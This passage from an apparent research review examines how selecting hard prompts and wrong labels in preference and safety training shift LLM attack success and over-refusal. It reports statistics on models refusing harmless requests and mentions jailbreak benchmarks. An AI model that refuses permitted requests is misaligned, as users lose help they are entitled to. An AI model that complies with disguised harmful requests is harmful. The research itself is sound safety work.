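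However, the same numbers are compatible with a substantial share of wrong labels. Suppose 10% of pairs are mislabeled, and another 26% are labeled correctly but too difficult for the 3B model, compared with only 9% for the 14B model. If each model ranks the pairs by its own loss, the useful share is 64% for the 3B model and 81% for the 14B model, even though the wrong labels are the same. Mislabeled pairs would make up 28% of the pairs the 3B model should skip and 53% of those the 14B model should skip.

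These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the capacity explanation may matter less for stronger models. As a model becomes able to learn from more of the difficult but correct pairs, wrong labels should make up a larger share of the pairs it still finds hard. The largest model in this experiment had 14 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show how much each cause would contribute to the harm in frontier models. Gao and colleagues did not test the causes separately, but researchers could do so by having people check a sample of hard pairs, then comparing the effect of removing the mislabeled pairs with that of removing an equal number of correct ones.

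### Giving misranked pairs less weight

FocalPO, the variant that Liu and colleagues proposed, partly reverses DPO's built-in emphasis on misranked pairs. Its loss is

FocalPO loss = −p^g log p

where p is the probability that the response recorded as better wins. In place of the focal loss's factor of (1 − p)^g, it has p^g, which shrinks toward zero as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong. The push on the margin becomes

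p^g × (1 − p) × (1 + g log p)

The weight follows a bell-shaped curve as the margin changes, so pairs that the model ranks confidently in either direction get less weight than those in between. The table compares three losses, using g = 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues chose for FocalPO.

| Margin | DPO | FocalPO, g = 0.05 | Focal loss, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (misranked) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
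| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| +3 (correctly ranked) | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.004 |

Liu and colleagues describe FocalPO's weight curve as highest near a margin of zero, but their formula puts the peak at about −2.2, so FocalPO still gives moderately misranked pairs the most weight. A pair with a margin of −3 gets 15 times the weight of one at +3, compared with 20 times under DPO.

Even this small change came with better scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.2% under DPO to 54.7% under FocalPO, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 challenging prompts, rose from 33.1% to 34.6%. With Mistral-7B, the win rates rose from 20.6% to 22.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 16.4% to 17.1% on Arena-Hard. It is hard to attribute all of these gains to the new weights, because the small β in the Mistral run tends to keep margins near zero, where FocalPO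 and DPO weight pairs almost alike.

Liu and colleagues also tried emphasizing misranked pairs, using the focal loss with g = 1. This gave worse results than DPO, while FocalPO, which downweights those pairs, gave better ones. But the focal loss is a much larger change to the weighting. It raises the ratio between the weights at reward margins of −3 and +3 from 20 under DPO to about 235, whereas FocalPO lowers it only to 15. The experiment is evidence that heavy emphasis on misranked pairs hurts, but mild emphasis might not.

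The results also don't explain why misranked pairs hurt. Liu and colleagues were responding to an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects pairs the model misranked before training, which could be true whether the labels are right or wrong. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a label-based explanation, that DPO's large updates can do harm when a pair is mislabeled or, as a separate problem, when its two responses are very similar.

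### Near-ties are a different kind of hard pair

Suppose the dataset contains two pairs for the question about dangerous doses of paracetamol. In one, both responses are helpful and accurate, and a rater slightly preferred the first. In the other, the label wrongly favors a refusal over a helpful answer. A well-trained model might give the first pair a margin near zero, with a loss of 0.69, and the second a margin of −3, with a loss of 3.05. The first pair is a near-tie whose label may be arbitrary, but learning that label would barely change when the model refuses. The second is a confident misranking, and learning its label would teach the model to over-refuse.

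A margin of −3 doesn't by itself show that a label is wrong, since a correct label that the model hasn't learned yet can have the same margin.

Pang and colleagues counted a preference pair as hard if language models had given its two responses similar ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and found that win rates fell as the rating gap shrank. They suggest this could happen even when the labels are correct, because DPO can reduce the probability of both responses, including the preferred one, when the two are nearly identical.

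Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, found a similar effect in image generation. They generated four images for each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained with DPO on different pairs. Pairs with the largest score gap gave the fastest and greatest improvement, pairs with the smallest gap improved the model slowly, and using all six pairs fell in between. The scores also determined the labels, so near-ties can be poor training data even when no pair is mislabeled by the reward model's standard. However, Chen and colleagues point out that a difference smaller than the noise in human judgments might not match what people prefer.

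The hard pairs that Gao and colleagues removed were not simply near-ties. When the team divided its data by loss into easy, medium and difficult pairs, the gaps between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, from both GPT-4 and a reward model, overlapped heavily across the three groups. The difficult pairs tended more toward negative gaps, though, where the scorer preferred the rejected response, as would happen if some labels were wrong.

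Pang and colleagues also used the 7,387 pairs closest to a tie for supervised fine-tuning. After running DPO on the other pairs, they trained the model on the preferred response from each close pair. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO, though its result on Arena-Hard was worse. Both responses in a close pair may be good, so imitating one can help even if the ranking is arbitrary.

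In safety data, both responses in a close pair may instead be bad. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that almost half the pairs in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset have a reward difference between 0 and 1. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the response labeled less harmful is often harmful itself. A model trained to imitate it could learn to comply with harmful requests.

### When favoring hard pairs helped

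Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on the pairs that Gao and colleagues would tend to discard. They compute a DPO-trained model's margin on every pair, keep the 10% with the lowest margins, and train a different model on those pairs. The table shows that second model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. It also shows how often separate reward models, trained on the same selections, scored the better response higher in the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

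| Dataset | Win rate: all pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | Safety accuracy: all pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 79.1% | 77.0% | 80.6% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 80.1% | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 74.2% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 80.8% | 79.1% | 82.2% |

Training on the hardest pairs gave a higher win rate than training on a random selection of the same size every time, but only by about one percentage point. It worked about as well as training on the full dataset, or better.

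Qi and colleagues describe their hard pairs as "boundary cases" in which the model is unsure which response is better. Their theoretical argument assumes that the model never reverses the recorded preference, which would make the margin negative. But in practice they rank pairs by signed margin, so the most confidently misranked pairs come first and near-ties come later. If the scoring model misranks more than a tenth of a dataset, every selected pair is misranked. Their results may therefore be evidence for training on misranked pairs, which did badly in the FocalPO experiment.

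The findings may conflict partly because difficulty was measured with different models. Gao and colleagues used models trained from the same starting point as the final one, so a hard pair was often too hard for the final model. Qi and colleagues used another model that had already been through preference training, and a pair that is hard for that model may not be too hard for the final one. The amount of data also differs, which matters because a developer who trains on only 10% of the pairs may gain little from easy, redundant ones.

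Qi and colleagues also report beating Selective DPO, but they tested it with only 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues recommend about half and found that keeping too few pairs hurts. Qi and colleagues describe Selective DPO as selecting pairs with large margins and low uncertainty in a reward model, which is not the procedure Gao and colleagues used.

One result suggests that the very hardest pairs may be harmful even with this method. On SHP, a collection of 385,000 human preferences, reward models trained on the hardest 10% had a safety accuracy of 80.6%, but those trained on the hardest 5% reached only 61.8%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because the hardest 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the hardest 10% of Skywork, which gave the best safety accuracy in the table. The cause could be wrong labels concentrated among the hardest pairs,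 or unusual prompts or responses, but Qi and colleagues did not check the labels.

In hard preference sampling, "hard" describes a rejected response rather than a whole pair. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, generate 100 responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. At each step, training contrasts the preferred response with one rejected response. Early in training, the method favors low-scoring rejected responses, which are easy to tell from the preferred one. By the end, it favors high-scoring rejected responses, which are close to the preferred one. This changes which responses the model compares, but not which prompts have the most influence.

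With such a large pool, the closest rejected response may be nearly as good as the preferred one, so this method emphasizes near-ties. It might train a model to choose one helpful answer about paracetamol over another, which wouldn't teach it to refuse. A wrong label on the preferred response would do more damage, because if that response is an unnecessary refusal, every rejected helpful answer pushes the model toward over-refusal.

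### The evidence on safety

Most of these studies measured general helpfulness. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test how well a model answers ordinary or challenging instructions, and a model could improve on both while refusing more permitted requests or answering more harmful ones.

The safety scores from Qi and colleagues are more relevant to the question, but they measure how a reward model ranks existing responses rather than what a trained assistant writes. They also combine all safety comparisons into one number, so they can't show whether a reward model favors refusals too often or too rarely.

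Zou and colleagues trained on two datasets with safety labels, Helpful and Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. On the first, hard preference sampling raised the average margin, measured without the constant β, from 0.35 under ordinary DPO to 2.72. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses more on safety, the margin barely changed, from −5.44 to −5.36. On prompts from that dataset, a language-model judge still preferred the new model's responses by 56% to 11%, with the rest tied. Zou and colleagues take larger margins as a sign of fewer harmful responses, but a margin compares the probabilities of two recorded responses, and the model may write neither. Only attack success and over-refusal rates would show whether the model refuses the right requests.

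Discarding hard pairs also carries a safety risk. When Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, it scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. They attribute the drop partly to the loss of pairs containing math problems and partly to the model no longer giving answers in the required format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. If the pairs that teach a model to recognize disguised harmful requests are similarly concentrated among the hard ones, discarding them could raise the attack success rate even as the win rate on general instructions improves.

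## What happens to refusals when safety training selects the hardest prompts?

The self-mined hardness experiment by Gupta and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. Training on harmful prompts alone made two models refuse most harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, whether the harmful prompts were hard or chosen at random. When the researchers added harmless prompts to the training data, selecting hard prompts rather than random ones made the models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Nobody checked the labels, so the experiment can't show whether wrong labels contributed to the refusals.

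### The hard half and a random half

For each prompt that had drawn both safe and harmful responses, the researchers picked one of the safe responses at random as the training target. A response counted as safe if at least two of the three judge models (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) classified it as safe. The target could be a refusal or a harmless answer. Each prompt kept the same target in every run.

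One run trained on the half of these prompts with the highest failure rates and another on a random half, which should include about half of the hardest ones. Two more runs alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as long role-play setups that end in an innocent request. For each harmless prompt, the target was a response that the same model had written and WildGuard had not classified as a refusal. A control run used only ordinary harmless prompts. The researchers ran all of these on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had its own pool of 2,488 prompts.

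The table shows attack success on the WildJailbreak collection of jailbreak prompts and refusal rates on two sets of harmless prompts. The "lookalike" prompts resemble jailbreaks and the "plain" ones do not.

| Training data | 8B: attack success | 8B: lookalikes refused | 8B: plain refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: lookalikes refused | 3B: plain refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
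| Plain harmless only (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hard half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hard half + lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half + lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

When the training data included no harmless prompts, their absence caused most of the over-refusal. Training on the random half raised the 8B model's refusal of lookalikes by 56 percentage points, and training on the hard half instead raised it by another five. On the 3B model, the hard half did slightly better than the random half. Both halves brought attack success close to zero and refusal close to its maximum, so the choice of prompts could make little difference.

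When the training data included lookalikes, training the 8B model on the hard half instead of the random half lowered the attack success rate by 2.8 points but raised the refusal rate on lookalikes by 19 points. For the 3B model, the differences were 3.4 and 13.8 points. On a second set of lookalikes, from the WildGuardMix dataset, the 8B model refused 51.2% after training on the hard half and 39.8% after training on the random half. The 3B model refused 72.5% and 54.5%, respectively. Neither half consistently led to more refusals of plain harmless prompts.

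The safety gain also depended on the test. On WildGuardMix's harmful prompts, the original 8B model had an attack success rate of 3.2%. Neither mixed run changed this much, with a rate of 2.9% for the run with hard prompts and 4.4% for the one with random prompts. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, both mixed runs brought the 8B model's attack success rate close to zero.

A developer could also make a model safer, but more prone to refusing, by using fewer lookalikes. Suppose attack success and refusal change along a straight line between the two random-half results as lookalikes are removed from the random-half mixture. The 8B model would then refuse about 58% of lookalikes when attack success reached 5.1%, whereas the hard half achieved the same attack success with 49% refusal. For the 3B model, the same calculation gives 75%, compared with 66% for the hard half. The increase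 in refusals from selecting hard prompts therefore isn't enough to show that it is the worse method. These estimates don't show that it is better either, because the real relationship may well be curved.

Each result comes from a single training run, and both models belong to the Llama 3 family. The researchers chose to report results at half of the pool after looking at how difficulty was distributed. The hard runs also presented prompts from hardest to easiest, while the random runs shuffled them, so the order could explain some of the difference between the halves.

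### Could wrong labels explain the difference?

Gupta and colleagues did not measure or add label noise, so the following is an inference. The 8B model's hard half started at a failure rate of about 0.094. If the judges wrongly flagged one in ten responses to a prompt that the model always handled safely, that prompt would be placed in the hard half.

Such a high rate of false alarms would be unlikely if the judges made independent mistakes, because each judge would have to be wrong about 19% of the time for two of the three to agree on a false alarm that often. This rate is more plausible if the judges share a weakness, such as reacting to an alarming topic when the response is a careful refusal.

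Occasional false alarms would mostly affect the easier half instead. If each judge independently flagged 10% of safe responses, a majority of judges would flag about two of every 64 safe responses. In the easier half of the 8B pool, 39% of the prompts had exactly one flagged response and 76% had at most three, so some of those prompts may never have produced a harmful response. This noise would make the random half easier than it looks, but it wouldn't put more wrong labels in the hard half.

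If the prompt really is harmful, a false alarm still leaves a safe response as the training target, and the only loss is that an easy prompt has replaced a harder one. A false alarm can create a bad training example when the dataset lists a harmless prompt as harmful. Suppose the model answers such a prompt 80% of the time and refuses it 20% of the time, and the judges flag half of the answers. The prompt then has a failure rate of 40%, which puts it well inside the hard half. A third of the responses the judges pass are refusals, so the chance that the target is a wrong refusal rises from 20% to 33%.

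Judges can also miss harmful responses, and these errors affect more training targets when prompts are hard. If the model complies harmfully with a prompt 80% of the time and the judges miss a tenth of those responses, they pass 20 safe responses and eight harmful ones out of every 100. The training target then has a 29% chance of being harmful, compared with about half a percent for a prompt with a true failure rate of 5%. These errors would teach the model to comply, yet the hard half lowered attack success in the mixed runs. Missed harmful responses were either uncommon or not influential enough to reverse the benefit.

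A simpler explanation works even if every label is right. Based on the published distribution of failure rates, the 8B model originally failed on roughly 38% of its responses to the hard half and 21% of those to the whole pool, which the random half should resemble. The hard half therefore required a larger change in behavior, while the lookalikes meant to balance it stayed the same. A stronger push toward caution would both lower attack success and raise refusal, as happened in both models. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that the hardest prompts teach aggressive refusal while a broader selection teaches finer distinctions.

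The same three models judged which training targets to use and measured attack success, so the test scores would not reveal mistakes the three share. WildGuard also had two roles, selecting the lookalike answers and counting refusals. To tell the explanations apart, people would need to check the prompts and targets in each half, then repeat the training with the errors corrected.

### How harmless cues become tied to refusal

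A harmful request usually contains much harmless material. For example, "Explain how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents" also mentions a filing cabinet and getting documents out of it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested whether training teaches models to refuse this harmless material too. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training prompt to remove only the harmful intent, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that GPT-4o would not answer.

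Fine-tuning can increase refusals even when the labels are correct. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on only harmful prompts and refusals. When most of the training weight went to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the model still refused 71% of the rewritten prompts, and 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details.

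The same study then used the rewritten prompts as harmless training data. The model refused 57% of ordinary requests from Koala, a dialogue dataset, when trained with about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, but only 21% when trained with just 248 rewritten prompts instead. Attack success on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones less closely left refusal on Koala at 55% to 60%.

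These effects are probably larger than a developer would see in practice. The model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which suggests unusually heavy-handed training, and the researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. But the result is consistent with the mixed runs in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, where lookalikes removed much of the over-refusal. It also explains why ordinary harmless prompts may not be enough, since they contain few of the cues that training on harmful prompts has tied to refusal.

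### Stock refusals and repeated openings

The wording of the target response also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split safety responses into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request," and the reasons for refusing. They fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier safety training, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They kept the safety prompts the same across runs and varied the form of the response.

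The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Partial or overcautious responses to these prompts do not count as answers. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful prompts.

| Response to harmful training prompts | Answered: XSTest | Answered: OKTest | Complied: AdvBench | Complied: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
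| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |

Removing the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered and slightly raised compliance on one of the two harmful sets. On four harder benchmarks, some built from jailbreaks, the model complied with 20% of harmful prompts when trained on reasons only and 21% when trained on the full response. The harmless greeting did almost as much damage as the stock refusal. Whether safety responses repeat the same opening therefore seems to matter more than whether that opening contains an apology. The model can learn to use the opening whenever it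 sees certain words, and the rest of the response follows from it.

Kim and Kim tested this by adding the stock refusal only to responses whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, down from 88%. For "steal", the rate fell from 64% to 52%. The evidence for the other words is weaker. The answer rate for harmless "money" prompts fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was chosen, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was chosen. Each test had only 50 prompts, so the difference between 36% and 42% is three prompts.

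If models learn to associate refusals with particular words this easily, the form of a wrong label could affect how many other prompts they wrongly refuse. A mislabeled question about paracetamol paired with a stock refusal might teach the model to refuse prompts containing "tablets" or "dangerous". The same question paired with an explanation of overdose risks might do less harm. Nobody has tested this directly. Gupta and colleagues used the model's own responses as targets and did not report how many were stock refusals, so that share may also have differed between their hard and random halves.

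### More safety data, and some wrong refusals in it

Over-refusal can also grow with the amount of safety data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 ordinary examples plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. Attack success on SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark, fell from 51% with 50 randomly chosen safety examples to 14% with 250 and 7% with 1,000. Most of this drop occurred by 250 examples, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts kept increasing noticeably as the researchers added more.

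Giving extra weight to hard harmful prompts, or sampling them more often, changes which prompts the model learns from and also increases the total influence of safety data. A developer can easily confuse the effects of these two changes. Gupta and colleagues avoided most of this problem by keeping the number of examples equal, but the hard examples were still more demanding to learn.

Pham and colleagues also came close to testing wrong refusals. They used WildGuard to sort a widely used collection of 2,483 safety examples by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the response refused it. One of the unnecessary refusals responds to "Research the laws regarding store robberies in Kentucky" by saying that robbery is illegal and warning the user to follow the law. It doesn't describe the laws, so it is a wrong label under almost any policy.

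The researchers then trained separate models on 50 examples of each type, including unnecessary refusals. Refusals of harmful instructions reduced harmful responses the most, while helpfulness on ordinary instructions stayed about the same for every type. But the researchers did not report how often these models refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which is where unnecessary refusals would most likely have an effect. Their best methods keep only refusals of harmful instructions and sample them across categories of harm, which should remove many wrong refusals if WildGuard detects them.

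### Training on harmless prompts that models refuse

Hard examples can also be harmless prompts that models misunderstand and wrongly refuse. Training on these should reduce over-refusal, but selecting prompts because models refuse them introduces the opposite kind of error, since some may be harmful and correctly refused.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 16,000 prompts meant to look harmful but be harmless. One language model wrote the prompts, and another judged whether each was harmless. A group of models then tried to answer them. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model refused it and another model found it harmless in a final check. People reviewed the 1,100 test prompts, but not the 15,000 training prompts.

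Filtering by refusal can concentrate labeling mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated prompts labeled harmless are harmful, and the filter keeps 90% of those and 30% of the rest. The filtered set then has 45 harmful prompts out of 330, so the error rate rises from 5% to 14%. The final check would remove some of them but might miss the subtle ones. Training on those that remain would push the model toward unsafe compliance.

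The target responses in FalseReject provide some protection. Each one describes the innocent and dangerous readings of a prompt, answers the innocent one in detail and explains the risk in the other. For the paracetamol question, such a response could give the daily limit and say when to call for emergency help. If careful raters disagree about whether the prompt is safe, training on this kind of response doesn't require choosing between their labels.

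Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five small base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 from FalseReject. They counted a response to a harmless prompt as useful if it answered fully, or if it helped in part while recognizing safety concerns. Adding the FalseReject examples raised Llama-3-8B's share of useful responses from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test and from 45% to 65% on difficult prompts from OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal. The model still responded safely to at least 95% of prompts in each of four harmful sets. The gain on OR-Bench is the fairer measure, because the FalseReject test uses prompts built by the same process as the training data. Neither result isolates the effect of choosing hard prompts, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on similar harmless prompts that models had not refused.

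Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found that simply adding borderline prompts was less reliable. As they trained models to refuse harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that looked harmful also rose. They estimated how much an update on one prompt would change the first word of the model's response to another. Harmful and harmful-looking prompts strongly affected each other throughout training, much as Chen, Hao and colleagues had found in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For a short time, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

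Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before standard safety training. That stage trains the model on 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts to push its internal representations of the two groups apart. The table compares this method with standard safety training alone and with standard safety training that includes the same XSTest prompts. "Answered" is the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model did not refuse, and "safe" is the share of responses to harmful prompts that were safe.

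| Model | Standard: answered | With XSTest: answered | Contrastive: answered | Standard: safe | With XSTest: safe | Contrastive: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Adding the borderline prompts directly helped only one of the three models on this test, while contrastive refinement helped all three with little effect on safety. However, contrastive refinement also reduced some general knowledge. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45% to 39%.

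These results show that borderline data can reduce over-refusal, but they depend on correctly sorted prompts. Contrastive refinement may be especially sensitive to labeling mistakes because its loss pushes harder on pairs the model separates poorly. If a harmless medication question were labeled harmful, the loss would push it strongly away from the harmless prompts because it resembles them. Lu and colleagues used expert-verified harmless prompts, but they drew the harmful ones at random from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and did not test the effect of wrong labels.

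### Hard cases in guard models

Guard models classify prompts and responses as safe or harmful, often to screen another model's inputs and outputs. Developers have trained several guard models on hard cases, and the rules for selecting those cases differ widely in how they handle probable labeling errors.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tried to separate difficult examples from annotation noise. Their guard model classified each training example four times and matched the label every time on 85% of them. They defined difficult examples as those with two or three matches and excluded those with one or none, which are the most likely to have wrong labels.

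This rule would remove many wrong labels but keep many contested ones. If the model has a 10% chance of matching a wrong label on each attempt, the example has about a 5% chance of producing two or three matches. If the model has a 50% chance of matching a contested label on each attempt, that chance rises to 62.5%. Training again with extra copies of the difficult examples raised the average F1 score (a combined measure of how many harmful items the model catches and how many of its alarms are correct) by about half a percentage point. Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples lowered the overall score. The researchers did not test training with the excluded examples, so the benefit of removing them is unknown.

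In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach, giving extra training to the examples their model always got wrong, but they cleaned the labels first. A language model, GLM-5.1, relabeled 1.9 million examples. Where it disagreed with the original label, it labeled the example three more times. If those three labels were unanimous, human experts confirmed the new label or removed the example. If they were split, the example received the label "Borderline". This gives contested cases their own category, although a split among one model's labels may not match disagreement among people.

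After initial training, the guard model made three attempts at each example. The researchers then ran another round of supervised training that repeated the examples it failed every time, followed by DPO on those it sometimes got right. The average F1 score rose from 0.860 to 0.864 after the supervised round and to 0.878 after DPO. In the supervised round, the score on SORRY-Bench's unsafe requests rose from 0.702 to 0.818, but the score on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.867. The model may have become more likely to label content harmful, though F1 scores alone can't confirm that. DPO brought the XSTest score back to 0.929.

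*GuardReasoner* (2025) also used DPO on hard cases. It excluded examples that the model always got right or always got wrong, then gave more weight to those with more wrong outputs. If an example has a wrong label that the model usually contradicts, one chance match could keep it in the training data and give it one of the largest weights. With four attempts and a 10% chance of a match on each, this would happen to about a third of such examples.

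None of these guard-model studies trained on the same hard examples with labels of different quality. DT-Guard's results are consistent with the idea that cleaning makes always-failed examples safe to use, but DT-Guard did not train on the uncleaned labels for comparison. A guard model also gives only a verdict, while an assistant trained on the same wrong label learns a whole response, including an opening that it may repeat on other prompts.

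## Does reinforcement learning on hard prompts withstand wrong rewards?

On tasks with checkable answers, reinforcement learning withstands random reward errors fairly well and systematic ones much less well. Safety training usually relies on a judge model or a rubric (a written list of criteria), which is more likely to produce systematic errors. None of the training studies below varied both prompt difficulty and the rate of wrong rewards, so the argument that hard prompts make wrong rewards more harmful rests mainly on calculation.

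### How GRPO compares responses

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model samples a group of responses to one prompt, and a checker or judge gives each response a reward. Training then makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of eight responses with rewards of 0 or 1, a single success makes the mean 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

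The only success in a group is reinforced most strongly, which helps if it is a rare correct solution. But suppose a model complies with a disguised harmful request in all eight responses, and the judge wrongly labels one of them safe. The model would have learned nothing from this group if the labels were all correct, but the error gives one harmful response an advantage of +2.65. If the judge independently misses 10% of harmful responses, 57% of such groups will contain at least one miss.

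Groups with identical rewards also give some protection against wrong labels. Suppose a dataset wrongly records "refuse" for the question about dangerous doses of paracetamol. If the model answers the question in all eight responses, they all fail and the label has no effect. Imitation learning would train the model on the written refusal even if the model would never produce it. The protection weakens quickly on borderline prompts. If the model refuses 2% of the time, 15% of groups contain a refusal that is wrongly rewarded, and if it refuses 10% of the time, 57% do.

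### The case for hard prompts

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) compared hard and easy prompts on two tasks with checkable answers: the GSM8K school mathematics dataset and a puzzle about tracking objects as they change places. They sampled five or ten answers to each problem and ranked the problems by how often the model succeeded. They then ran GRPO on a tenth of the problems, with the same number of responses and training steps each time. The table shows the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

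| Task and model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

Pikus and colleagues report a headline gain of up to 47% from training on the hardest tenth of examples, compared with 3% to 15% from easy examples, although the largest gain in their detailed results is about 40 points. The hardest tenth's advantage over a random tenth is much smaller, at 1 to 5 points on GSM8K and 4 to 15 points on the puzzle. The puzzle's hardest tenth contained only about 12 problems.

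The researchers attribute the benefit to how often a group contains both successes and failures. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this happened in 34% of training steps with the hardest tenth of problems, 19% with a random tenth and 4% with the easiest tenth. The model soon solved the easy problems every time and had nothing more to learn from them. Other researchers have found that models trained with GRPO learn fastest from prompts they solve about half the time. This is compatible with the result, because a model can reach that success rate on hard problems as it improves but has already passed it on easy ones.

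Pikus and colleagues did not add wrong answers to the data. A problem whose answer key is wrong would probably end up in the hardest tenth, because the model would rarely match the key. For the same reason, most of its groups would contain only failures, and the model would learn nothing from them. Hard-prompt selection can tolerate such problems as long as the model rarely produces the wrong answer listed in the key.

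### Random mistakes mostly slow learning

A wrong reward is either a false positive, which rewards an incorrect response, or a false negative, which withholds the reward from a correct one. These errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the prompt or response, such as whether a keyword appears.

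Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied random mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems, with groups of eight, and flipped some of the verdicts from the unit tests. They summarized the noise with one number:

J = share of correct responses rewarded − share of wrong responses rewarded

The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

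| Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

When J is positive, correct responses receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, so the model still improves. When J is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and when it is negative, wrong responses receive higher rewards on average. Rad and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that noise with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final result. Their training runs were too short to confirm that the final result stays the same.

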